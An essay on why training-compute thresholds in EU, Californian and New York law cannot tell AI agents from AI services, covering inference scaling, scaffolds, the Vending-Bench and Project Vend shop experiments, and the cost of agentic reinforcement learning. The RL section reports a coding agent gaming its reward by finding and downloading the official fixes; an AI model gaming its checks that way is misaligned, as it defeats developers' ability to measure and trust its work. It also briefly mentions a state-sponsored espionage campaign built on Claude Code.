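# Why training-compute controls cannot separate AI agents from AI services

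## Agents, services and the thresholds on training compute

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. If a developer uses more than that amount to train an AI model, legal duties apply to the model or its developer, such as notifying a government, publishing safety documents or reporting accidents. The European Union, California and New York have all enacted such thresholds, and the United States had a federal one from October 2023 until January 2025. Computation appealed to lawmakers mainly because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because a developer can work out the amount before training begins.

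The thresholds apply to models, but much of the worry about advanced AI concerns what people build from them. One system translates a contract and stops, while another works towards a loosely worded goal for days, choosing its own steps. The same trained model can run both, so it is far from obvious that the amount of compute used in training gives any hint of which one somebody has built.

### Training, inference and the two kinds of system

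The models these laws cover consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets those numbers. The developer repeatedly runs data through the model, compares the output with the right answer, and uses an algorithm to adjust the parameters slightly so that the error shrinks. For a language model, the data is mostly text, and the right answer is whatever comes next in the text.

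Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, one long run on a broad dataset. This produces a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but makes a poor product because it continues text and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training then adapts the base model to a particular use. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm changes its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

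Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing its weights. One request takes far less computation than a training run. But for a model with hundreds of millions of users, inference can use several orders of magnitude more computation in total than training did, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. A training-compute threshold does not count any of this inference, including any extra that an operator runs to get better answers from the same model.

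An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions with little human direction. A service is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request, with limited resources, and then stops. Many products fall between the two. For example, a programming assistant that spends three hours finding and fixing a fault chooses dozens of its own actions, but it has one task and stops when that task is done. The difference is one of degree and depends on how broad the goal is, how long the system runs and what resources it may use.

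### Drexler's proposal

The idea of supplying advanced AI as services comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) disputed a common picture in earlier writing on AI risk, in which a highly intelligent machine is a single rational agent that has its own goals and rewrites itself to become smarter. Drexler pointed out that AI research consists of separate tasks (designing algorithms, building benchmarks, testing, talking to clients) and that engineers can automate each of them without building such an agent. Taken far enough, this automation produces what he called comprehensive AI services, a set of systems that can together do anything a general agent could do, including developing new services on demand.

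On this account, a service is safe because it is limited. Drexler described services as typically optimized "to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His main example is translation. A translator maps one text to another and then finishes. It may benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology or chemistry, and engineers could make that knowledge superhuman, but optimizing the system for quality and efficiency would direct all of it at the translation. Acquiring money or resisting shutdown would only interfere. Those subgoals make sense for a system with open-ended aims about the distant future, and Drexler argued that intelligence alone does not produce such aims.

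In the report, Drexler treats agents as one class of product among others, and he expects some services to come from "task-oriented agents" that plan and act within a given job. He sets apart general agents with broad, open-ended goals, especially those that modify themselves. Looking back in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that the abstract model fits the era of large language models "quite well", though the technology had developed in ways he had not foreseen.

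A world of AI services still has a problem with agents, because the same capable services would make a dangerous general agent easier to build. Drexler lists this among the risks of his own model. He argued that AI-based security services, if already in place and strong enough, could constrain a general agent built later, even a superintelligent one. He also asked for early work on ways to detect potential bad actors. Defenders need to know where to look, so people drawn to the services model would like to know who is building general agents, preferably before the agents run. A government list of the largest training runs seems like a natural place to start, and the threshold laws come close to producing one.

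### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, performed during training. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

For language models there is a simple and widely used estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from what a computer does with each token. Running it forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 operations. Working backward from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes roughly twice as much, so another 4. (In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, N counts the ones that are on.)

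Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³ operations, or almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the European threshold. A model half the size trained on twice the data would reach the same total. Inference skips the backward pass and takes only about 2 operations per parameter per token. The example model would therefore have to process some 50 trillion tokens in use before its inference compute matched its training compute, and none of those tokens would change the training-compute figure used in the law.

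Hardware gives a second way to calculate the same number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip from a few years ago, which performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, and more in practice, because chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler estimate the rental cost at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. They call their hourly price rather optimistic, and their estimates exclude staff and all computation outside the final large run.

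### What crossing the line triggers

The two state laws share their definitions almost word for word, as a comparison of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with the Californian statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, makes plain. For the European regulation and the former federal order, Heim and Koessler summarize the duties article by article. As of October 2026 the position is this:

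| Law | Line (operations) | Status | Main duties above the line | Notification or registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force since August 2024 | Presumption of "systemic risk"; model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, serious-incident reports, cybersecurity | Provider notifies the European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Reports on the security of model weights and on the results of adversarial testing | Developer notified the federal government of current and planned training |
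| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency report on release; critical safety incidents reported within 15 days. Large developers also publish a safety framework and report on risks from internal use | No registration |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, with 72 hours to report an incident | Large developers file a disclosure statement with the state, which publishes a list of them |

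Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building* confirms the Californian start date. New York's law took longer to finalize. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

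In both states a "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each act also covers a developer who has begun training a model and intends to exceed the compute threshold, so the act can apply before the model is finished. All three surviving laws count post-training compute towards the total in some form.

New York's disclosure statement is the closest thing in American law to a register of who builds the most powerful models. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, which it must renew every two years. The statute requires the company's names and addresses, its principal owners, and three contacts for official inquiries. The state office can ask for more, but nothing on the statutory list concerns what the company's models do or how independently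 they do it. The transparency report, a separate document that every frontier developer must publish in both states, comes slightly closer to covering this because it must state the model's "intended uses". For a general-purpose model, that list can be extremely long, and it describes the uses the developer has in mind, which may differ from what a customer builds.

Both acts leave autonomy out of the test for who has duties, which is a little odd because they were plainly written with agents in mind. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. It also includes a model that commits a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Both acts define an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The omission may be quite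 deliberate, because the test covers every very large model and a large developer must then assess the danger.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the definition of a frontier developer excludes a company that only uses, hosts or builds on other people's models, for instance through an API (a connection that lets its software send requests to a model on someone else's servers). Such a company could build a highly autonomous agent on another developer's model and have no duties under New York's act. The model's developer would have the same duties whether its customers built agents or translation services.

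### The case for counting compute

Probably the most careful defence of these thresholds is a paper that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They argue first that training compute correlates with capability, and so with risk. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction error. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability. More capable models can do more damage if they are misused or pursue the wrong objectives, and more people come to rely on them.

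Compute is also a more practical measure than its rivals. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, so developers plan it in detail and can estimate the total compute before they start. A regulator can then ask for precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Outsiders can check the figure too, because a cloud company knows how much computing a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Cheating is hard, at least in the short run, because using less compute with the same design and training method produces a weaker model. Large runs are also expensive, which keeps universities and small firms mostly out of scope.

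California has written several of these virtues into law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. The factors it must consider, listed on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, include how early a developer can know that the law applies, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it, but not whether the definition picks out models that act on their own.

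Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. The models that reach a fixed threshold are therefore more capable each year, while models that would once have needed enough compute to exceed it can be trained with less. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, had argued earlier in 2024 that such thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that this objection misunderstands the purpose of a threshold. They think regulators should use it as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, then decide what happens next by evaluating what those models can do.

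Unlike the statutes, they would count only pre-training compute, partly because the scaling laws describe pre-training and partly because fine-tuning usually used only around 1% as much compute in the 2024 data. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If both figures are right, some of the most consequential changes to a model barely affect its measured compute, even if post-training is counted.

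This defence of training compute as a filter for capability seems to me hard to improve on, and nobody has proposed an alternative filter that costs as little and can be applied as early.

Heim and Koessler review candidate measures, including capability evaluations and the number of users, and reject these two as first filters because the figures are available too late. Any measure of agency has the same problem, since how a system behaves over many steps depends on what people do with the model after training.

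They use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything beyond these, such as calls to other models and tools, and they recommend that rules about how people apply a model should usually rest on criteria other than compute. "Agent" and "service" both describe systems. Drexler's translator could draw on as much knowledge as any amount of training can supply and still be a service. Training compute might still be weak evidence, because a model has to be fairly competent before it can complete a long task without help. A very small training run may therefore at least suggest that a model is not a capable general agent. Above that level, does training compute help predict whether a model will run as an agent or as a service?

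## How one trained model becomes either an agent or a service

The 100-billion-parameter model described above took almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Suppose its developer sells API access to two companies. One uses the model to translate documents. A customer uploads a contract and gets it back in another language. The other company tells the model to run a small online shop at a profit and leaves it to do so for months.

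### Two products, one set of weights

Both companies send requests to the same model weights, so the differences between their systems arise after training. The model's training compute was fixed when training ended, and the developer's notification to the European Commission covers a single model, whoever rents it.

| | Translation service | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion |
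| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| European notification | One entry for the model | The same entry |
| Further training | Optional, e.g. on legal translations | Optional, e.g. on long tasks |
| Tools | None, or a glossary | Email, web search, stock records, price changes |
| Memory | Nothing after the job | Notes and databases that last for months |
| Loop | One pass through the document | Repeats until something stops it |
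| Permissions | Read one file, return one file | Write to strangers, set prices, perhaps spend money |
| Running budget | About 6,000 tokens a contract | About 25 million tokens a run |

Of these differences, only further training would alter the weights. The translation company might fine-tune on legal texts, and the shop company might pay for reinforcement learning on long tasks, which costs more and can change the model more, but neither has to. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's general-purpose model Claude ran a real shop in the office lunchroom. The staff gave Claude instructions and tools but did not train a model specifically to be a shopkeeper. In a blog post on the experiment, also titled *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the opening of those instructions, which told Claude that it owned a vending machine and added: "Your task is to generate profits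 from it". Those few lines of text set the open-ended goal that makes this system an agent and not a service.

The budgets in the table are rough. A 2,000-word contract takes perhaps 3,000 tokens to read and another 3,000 to write out in translation. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on the example model. The agent's 25 million tokens come from a simulated shop described below. They would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on the same model, which is as much as translating some 4,000 contracts but only one two-millionth of the compute used in training.

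### The agent loop

The simulated shop is the work of Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, a test of whether language models can run a simple business for months of simulated time. The two are founders of Andon Labs, which also built the hardware and software behind Anthropic's real shop. Their agent is close to the simplest possible, and each turn goes like this:

1. **Context.** Ordinary software assembles a text for the model to read. It contains the task, the available tools and the last 30,000 tokens of history.
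2. **Proposed action.** The model generates more text. Usually this includes a request to use a tool, such as an email to a wholesaler with the quantities to order.
3. **Tool call.** The software finds the request in the text and runs the matching program.
4. **Result.** The program returns something, perhaps a stock count or an error message, and the software adds it to the history.
5. **Repeat.** The software builds a new context and calls the model again. It stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the business cannot pay its $2 daily fee for ten days in a row.

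The weights are used only while the model generates text. Everything else happens in software that the operator controls and can change in minutes. Some apparent traits of the agent, such as persistence and memory, come partly from this software. When a model answered without using a tool, for example, the software sent it a message to keep going. The context held only the most recent 30,000 tokens, so Backlund and Petersson gave the agent a scratchpad and two kinds of database for storing and looking up facts. Anthropic gave the model running its real shop a note-taking tool because the shop's full history would not have fit in the context either.

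Without the loop, the same model answers once and stops, which is how the translation company uses it. A service that translates long documents may also run the model in a loop, page by page, but a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance, whereas in an agent the model's output determines the next step.

Permissions can change how independent an agent is without changing anything else. Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that the shopkeeper agent always had to check with a human before making a purchase. With that access, the agent could have spent money on its own without any change to its weights. The experiment also used the same model, with different instructions and tools, to run a second agent, a "CEO" that set sales targets and decided on discount requests.

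In the second phase of the experiment, the shop mostly stopped having weeks that lost money. Anthropic thinks the new tools helped, and so did instructions that made the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer. But Anthropic also switched to newer versions of Claude, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the software around the model. People still stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. The business has grown since, and *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that it led to AI-run stores and cafes within about a year.

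### Spending more compute on each task

The running budget matters most for the threshold laws, because more inference can make the same weights more capable, an effect called inference scaling. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) divides inference-scaling methods into sequential and parallel.

Sequential scaling lets the model work for longer on one attempt. It may write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, or draft an answer and revise it. Parallel scaling runs several independent attempts and then picks one, by majority vote or with some kind of checker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts really are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

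1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the attempts were independent, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time would solve it at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. Real attempts tend to fail in the same ways, so the gain is usually smaller. Somebody also has to recognize the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a computer program that comes with tests and hard when it is a business plan.

An operator can also run many copies at once and give them different parts of a job. By one estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, the chips that trained a frontier model can run "millions" of copies of it. Longer reasoning uses the same chips, so if each task needs a hundred times as much inference, only a hundredth as many copies can run.

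The best recent measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual, all with the same scaffold. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points, though they used only twelve problems and the gain varied greatly between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. But a budget about 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test, and nearly doubling an already large budget on a programming test also added only 0.3.

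Parallel attempts gave similarly mixed results. Splitting a fixed budget into ten short attempts, and counting a success if any of them was right, raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it barely helped, and three of the newest models did worse than with one long attempt. Inference scaling can therefore improve results, but how much depends heavily on the task.

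### Ord's argument about thresholds

If inference can stand in for training, a law that counts only training will misjudge some models. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, put rough numbers on the problem. He started from earlier research suggesting that ten times as much inference on a task often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, and offered a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

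effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

In his example, a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and an operator then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference. The exponent becomes 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Its training compute is a tenth of the European line, but it performs like a model trained with about ten times the compute set by the American ones. The rule is very approximate. If ten times the inference is worth only about three times the pre-training, the result is 10²⁶, and if it is worth the full ten times, the result is 10²⁸. On the middle estimate, about 27 times the usual inference would lift this model to the European line.

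Ten thousand times the inference sounds unaffordable, and for a product with many users it would be. Ord's appendix shows why it may not be for one agent. With the constants put back in, his formula for the total compute used over a model's life is

total ≈ 6ND + post-training + 2N × d × I

where d is the number of requests and I is the number of tokens per request. Suppose the example model normally answers in 1,000 tokens. Raising one answer to 10 million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a five-millionth of the original training run. Doing the same for ten billion requests would take 2,000 times as much compute as training did. An operator with a few important tasks can therefore scale up inference far more than a mass-market service can, and somebody running a single ambitious agent is in exactly that position.

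All this concerns what Ord calls inference-at-deployment, the computation spent when a finished model serves a request. He separates it from inference-during-training, in which a developer runs a model at length, keeps the improved output and trains a model on it. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, a search program used those suggestions to look many moves ahead, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose. After many rounds, the network alone played at the level of a human professional, with a rating of 3,055. Adding search raised the rating to 5,185, far above the best humans.

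The distinction matters because the law treats the two kinds of inference differently. Ord's revised essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), notes that inference-during-training counts towards the European threshold because it is part of how the developer makes the model. Ord worries that a company could make its internal models much more capable before anyone outside knew. Inference-at-deployment happens after the count has ended, and an operator can change it for a single customer from one day to the next.

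Some of what a scaffold adds at deployment may be hard to train into the model itself, at least without letting the model reason for longer. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments that trained student models to reproduce the results of a teacher model with a scaffold. Students the same size as the teacher performed worse than the scaffolded teacher. Larger students, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap.

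Ord first concluded that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. A revised threshold that counted inference would depend on how people use a model, whereas the existing ones are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". In the revised essay, he writes only that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds, and that lawmakers need not abandon them. He reasons that many methods reach a plateau where more inference doesn't help, and that models with large training runs benefit from inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with a lot of training. He also suggests a lower threshold for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference.

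That seems the better reading of the evidence. The gains McFadyen and colleagues measured vary so much between tasks that a single exchange rate of 0.7 can't be right for every task. But Ord's argument only requires the rate to be high on some important tasks, and it clearly is.

### Gains from outside the model

Inference is one of several ways to improve a system without a new base model. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI call these improvements "non-model gains" and describe three kinds that exist today.

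*Inference gain* comes from using more computation at run time. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3-mini when researchers had it generate many answers and repeatedly combine them. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

*Systems gain* comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and narrow fine-tuning. The main example is Google's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maintainers. Another example is a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a spying campaign in the autumn of 2025. Building a good scaffold takes skill, but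 anyone can copy it once somebody publishes the design.

*Asset gain* comes from assets that the developer and its testers did not have, such as classified data or specialized military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. They acknowledge that the gain from truly restricted assets is very hard to estimate, because the people who could measure it keep the assets secret.

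The paper argues a position using evidence from other people's work, mostly individual successes. It doesn't claim that every product built on a model is more capable than the model, and most aren't. Goemans and colleagues mention language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer-service agents as very different systems built on the same kind of underlying model.

Systems gains can also be hard to tell apart from inference gains. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares several scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, while keeping the model and its reasoning setting the same. One scaffold simply had the agent report any difficulty and then continue, and scores rose. But the scaffolds that scored higher also used more tokens, so some of the apparent systems gain may be inference gain. Higher scores could also be the cause of the extra token use, since an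 agent that reaches a later level has more to do. It makes no difference to a training-compute threshold which explanation is right.

### The threshold as a test for agency

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, finds that every existing threshold regime uses training compute to trigger its duties, and none uses inference compute. The European code of practice does call for developers to consider inference when they assess risk, as Ord points out, but only for models that the law already covers. Using these thresholds to identify agents would produce two kinds of error.

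Training-compute controls would catch services. A company that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and used it only for the kind of translation service Drexler described would have the duties of a frontier developer. That may be quite right for a law about capable models, since somebody could steal the weights and put them to another use. But if the controls are meant to find agents, this case is a false positive.

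Training-compute controls would also miss agents built on smaller models. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained with an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European threshold. R1 matched the reported performance of o1, then a leading OpenAI model. Extra inference only partly explains this, since reinforcement learning had taught R1 to reason at length. Anyone can download R1 and run it in a loop with tools, creating an agent that no threshold would flag. A single task for such an agent can involve hundreds of calls to the model, each with its own long reasoning.

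Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover R1, but also many more models used only as chatbots and translators. A threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would cover fewer services but miss more agents.

No training-compute threshold can separate agents from services built on the same model, because the model's training compute is the same for every customer. Suppose 10,000 companies rent the example model and 100 of them build agents. The model is above the European threshold for all 10,000, so looking up its training compute doesn't help a regulator tell which companies have built agents. The chance that a given company has built one is still 1%.

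### How far the base model sets the limit

A serious objection is that a scaffold only passes text to a model and carries out the model's output. If the model can't plan a month of business, an agent built by running it in a loop will fail at that task too. On this view, regulators should still focus on the base model, and scaffolds and budgets are a distraction.

A good deal of evidence supports it. Backlund and Petersson gave every model the same loop, the same tools and $500 to start. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, ended with an average net worth of $2,218, while Gemini 2.0 Pro ended with $274. Even the best model had disastrous runs. In one, it believed a delivery had arrived before it had, failed to stock the vending machine, announced that the business had closed and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee.

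Larger token budgets don't make up for a weak model either. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on a 32-step simulated cyberattack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The oldest model in that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving well before the end, apparently because it lacked ability rather than tokens. On most of their tests, newer models also solved harder problems when given the same large budgets. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a similar result for agents assigned to improve other models. Extra tokens helped when the target was an easy benchmark. On a hard mathematics contest, 14 million additional tokens led to one more solved problem, which may have been luck. The agents used the tokens to refine their initial strategy and did not find a better one.

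Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection and concede much of it. Big Sleep and other celebrated agents ran on models at or near the frontier. Better base models may even make scaffolds more valuable, because a complex arrangement of tools and agents needs a competent model. They reply that systems below the frontier matter too. As cheap and widely available models improve, more people can reach a given dangerous capability by adding inference and tools, even if the most capable systems always run on the newest models. They want to keep the rules on models and add other kinds.

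This is a good reply about misuse, since harm depends partly on how many people can cause it, but it doesn't answer the objection about capability. The base model does limit what an agent can do, and training compute is a guide to that limit, though only a rough one. In the vending-machine test, GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI sold as the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, finished with $582 on average, compared with $335 for the larger model. Each model had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the difference may be chance, but it gives little reason to think that size alone determines how well a model runs a shop.

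The objection still supports treating training compute as an upper bound on capability. A very small training run is evidence that a model can't support a capable general agent, whatever loop someone puts around it. A large run is not evidence that anyone has built such an agent, since most users of a strong model may want translations. It is difficult to say how small a run must be, because better scaffolds and bigger budgets keep lowering the threshold, and a developer can lower it further with another round of training on long tasks.

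## Reinforcement learning that turns an existing model into an agent

Developers can change the weights of a finished model so that it works better in a loop with tools. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL) on long tasks, often called agentic RL. A company can do this to an open-weight model that it did not train. Several published runs made a model much better at acting as an agent while using less than 1% of the European compute threshold. Other companies now report spending more on this stage than was spent on the base model.

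### Learning from scored attempts

In pre-training, the text supplies a right answer for every token. Agents' tasks rarely come with anything so convenient. A programmer can repair a faulty program in many ways, and what matters is whether it works afterwards. Agentic RL therefore lets the model try the task, scores the result and adjusts the weights accordingly:

1. The training software picks a task and starts a fresh environment for it, such as an isolated copy of a software project with a known fault. The environment includes tools for searching files, editing them and running commands.
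2. The model works on the task in an agent loop until it submits an answer or runs out of time. The record of this attempt is a rollout.
3. The same model attempts the same task several more times from the beginning. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
4. A program scores each rollout. For a coding task, it usually runs the project's own tests.
5. An algorithm changes the weights to make the choices in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse rollouts less likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch of tasks.

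The agent loop in step 2 can be the same software that customers will use. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built mostly at Microsoft, that connects an existing scaffold to the training software, so the model practises with the tools and memory it will have later. The weights adapt to that particular scaffold, which makes the distinction between model and system somewhat less clear.

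The model learns to do whatever earns a high score, which may not be what the developer wanted. He and colleagues caught their coding agent looking through a project's history for the official fix and downloading the correct source code from the internet. They had to hide the history and cut off most network access so that the score would measure programming ability again.

### The group-relative objective

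Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for step 5. It compares each rollout with the others on the same task. If a group has G rollouts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose the model tries a task eight times and succeeds twice, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase

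J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − β × KL

Lᵢ is the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout i. ρᵢₜ is each token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. J increases when ρ rises for tokens with a positive advantage or falls for tokens with a negative one. The clip function removes the incentive to move ρ further than ε from 1 in a single update, which keeps training stable. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference version, usually the one training started from.

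In words, the model becomes more likely to do what it did in its better-than-average attempts at a task, and less likely to do what it did in the others. Developers vary the details. For example, the programming-tool company Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing by it exaggerates tiny differences when every rollout in a group is equally correct (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

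If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. He and colleagues therefore ran their model four times on each candidate task before training and removed the tasks it always solved. They kept about 5,000 tasks that it sometimes solved and added only 1,000 that it had failed every time.

### Counting the cost

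The rules of thumb for training and inference also give the cost of RL. For a model with N active parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it about 6N, so

RL compute ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on

If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, each token takes 8N floating-point operations, compared with 6N in pre-training. Text that the model only reads, such as the output of a command, takes about as much compute per token as generated text. The algorithm doesn't reward or penalize the model for that text, but the computer still processes it during both generation and training.

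Because only the parameters active for each token count toward training compute, RL on some very large models takes relatively little compute. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model that Cursor started from, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for each token, so RL on it takes about as much compute per token as RL on an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the context grows. The fuller formula used by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues adds 2 × layers × attention width × context length operations per token to a forward pass. For a model with 64 layers and an attention width of 8,192, which are plausible dimensions for a 32-billion-parameter model, 64,000 tokens of context add about 6.7 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, roughly doubling the computation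 in the forward pass. The term matters little in pre-training, which mostly uses short contexts, but agents' rollouts are long.

It also leaves out the other computers involved, any second model that does the scoring, and failed runs. People also have to build the environments, which can cost more than the chips, and that spending doesn't count as training compute. In an article for the research organization Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year.

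### DeepSWE

The best-documented open example is DeepSWE, a programming agent that the cloud company Together AI and the research team Agentica trained in 2025. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used only RL. According to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), the training used 4,500 programming tasks and took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. In each of 200 steps, the model attempted 64 tasks eight times each, for a total of 102,400 rollouts.

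Six days on 64 chips is 9,216 chip-hours. An H100 can perform at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the number format usually used for training, so the run cannot have taken more than

9,216 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.3 × 10²² FLOP

That is 0.33% of the European threshold and 0.033% of the American ones. The true figure is probably much lower, because chips sit idle for much of an RL run. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in RL, compared with 15% to 35% in pre-training. At those RL rates, DeepSWE's RL run would have taken between 1.6 × 10²¹ and 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

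Counting tokens gives a similar answer. If every rollout had filled the 64,000-token context the team used for testing, the 102,400 rollouts would have held about 6.6 billion tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, they would have taken about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a bit more with attention included.

The base model's training compute can only be estimated. Alibaba says the training data for its Qwen3 family totals about 36 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on all of them, 6ND gives 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSWE's RL added at most 0.5% to that. If the model was trained on only a tenth of the data, RL still added less than 5%. On the larger estimate, Qwen3-32B is below the European threshold, and someone could repeat the whole DeepSWE run more than ninety times before the total crossed it.

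The training raised the share of problems the model solved in one attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, from 23% to 42%. The share reached 59% when the team ran 16 attempts at each problem and used other models and tests to pick the best. The model also learned to look for a project's existing tests and check that its changes hadn't broken anything, and to think at length about hard steps but only briefly about routine ones.

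Qwen3-32B could already act as an agent before this training, since it solved 23% of the problems. RL turned it from a poor agent into a fairly good one. The experiment gives little evidence of how much the model improved outside programming. There is also some doubt about the test, because OpenAI later found that leading models could reproduce some of its official solutions from memory and stopped reporting scores on it.

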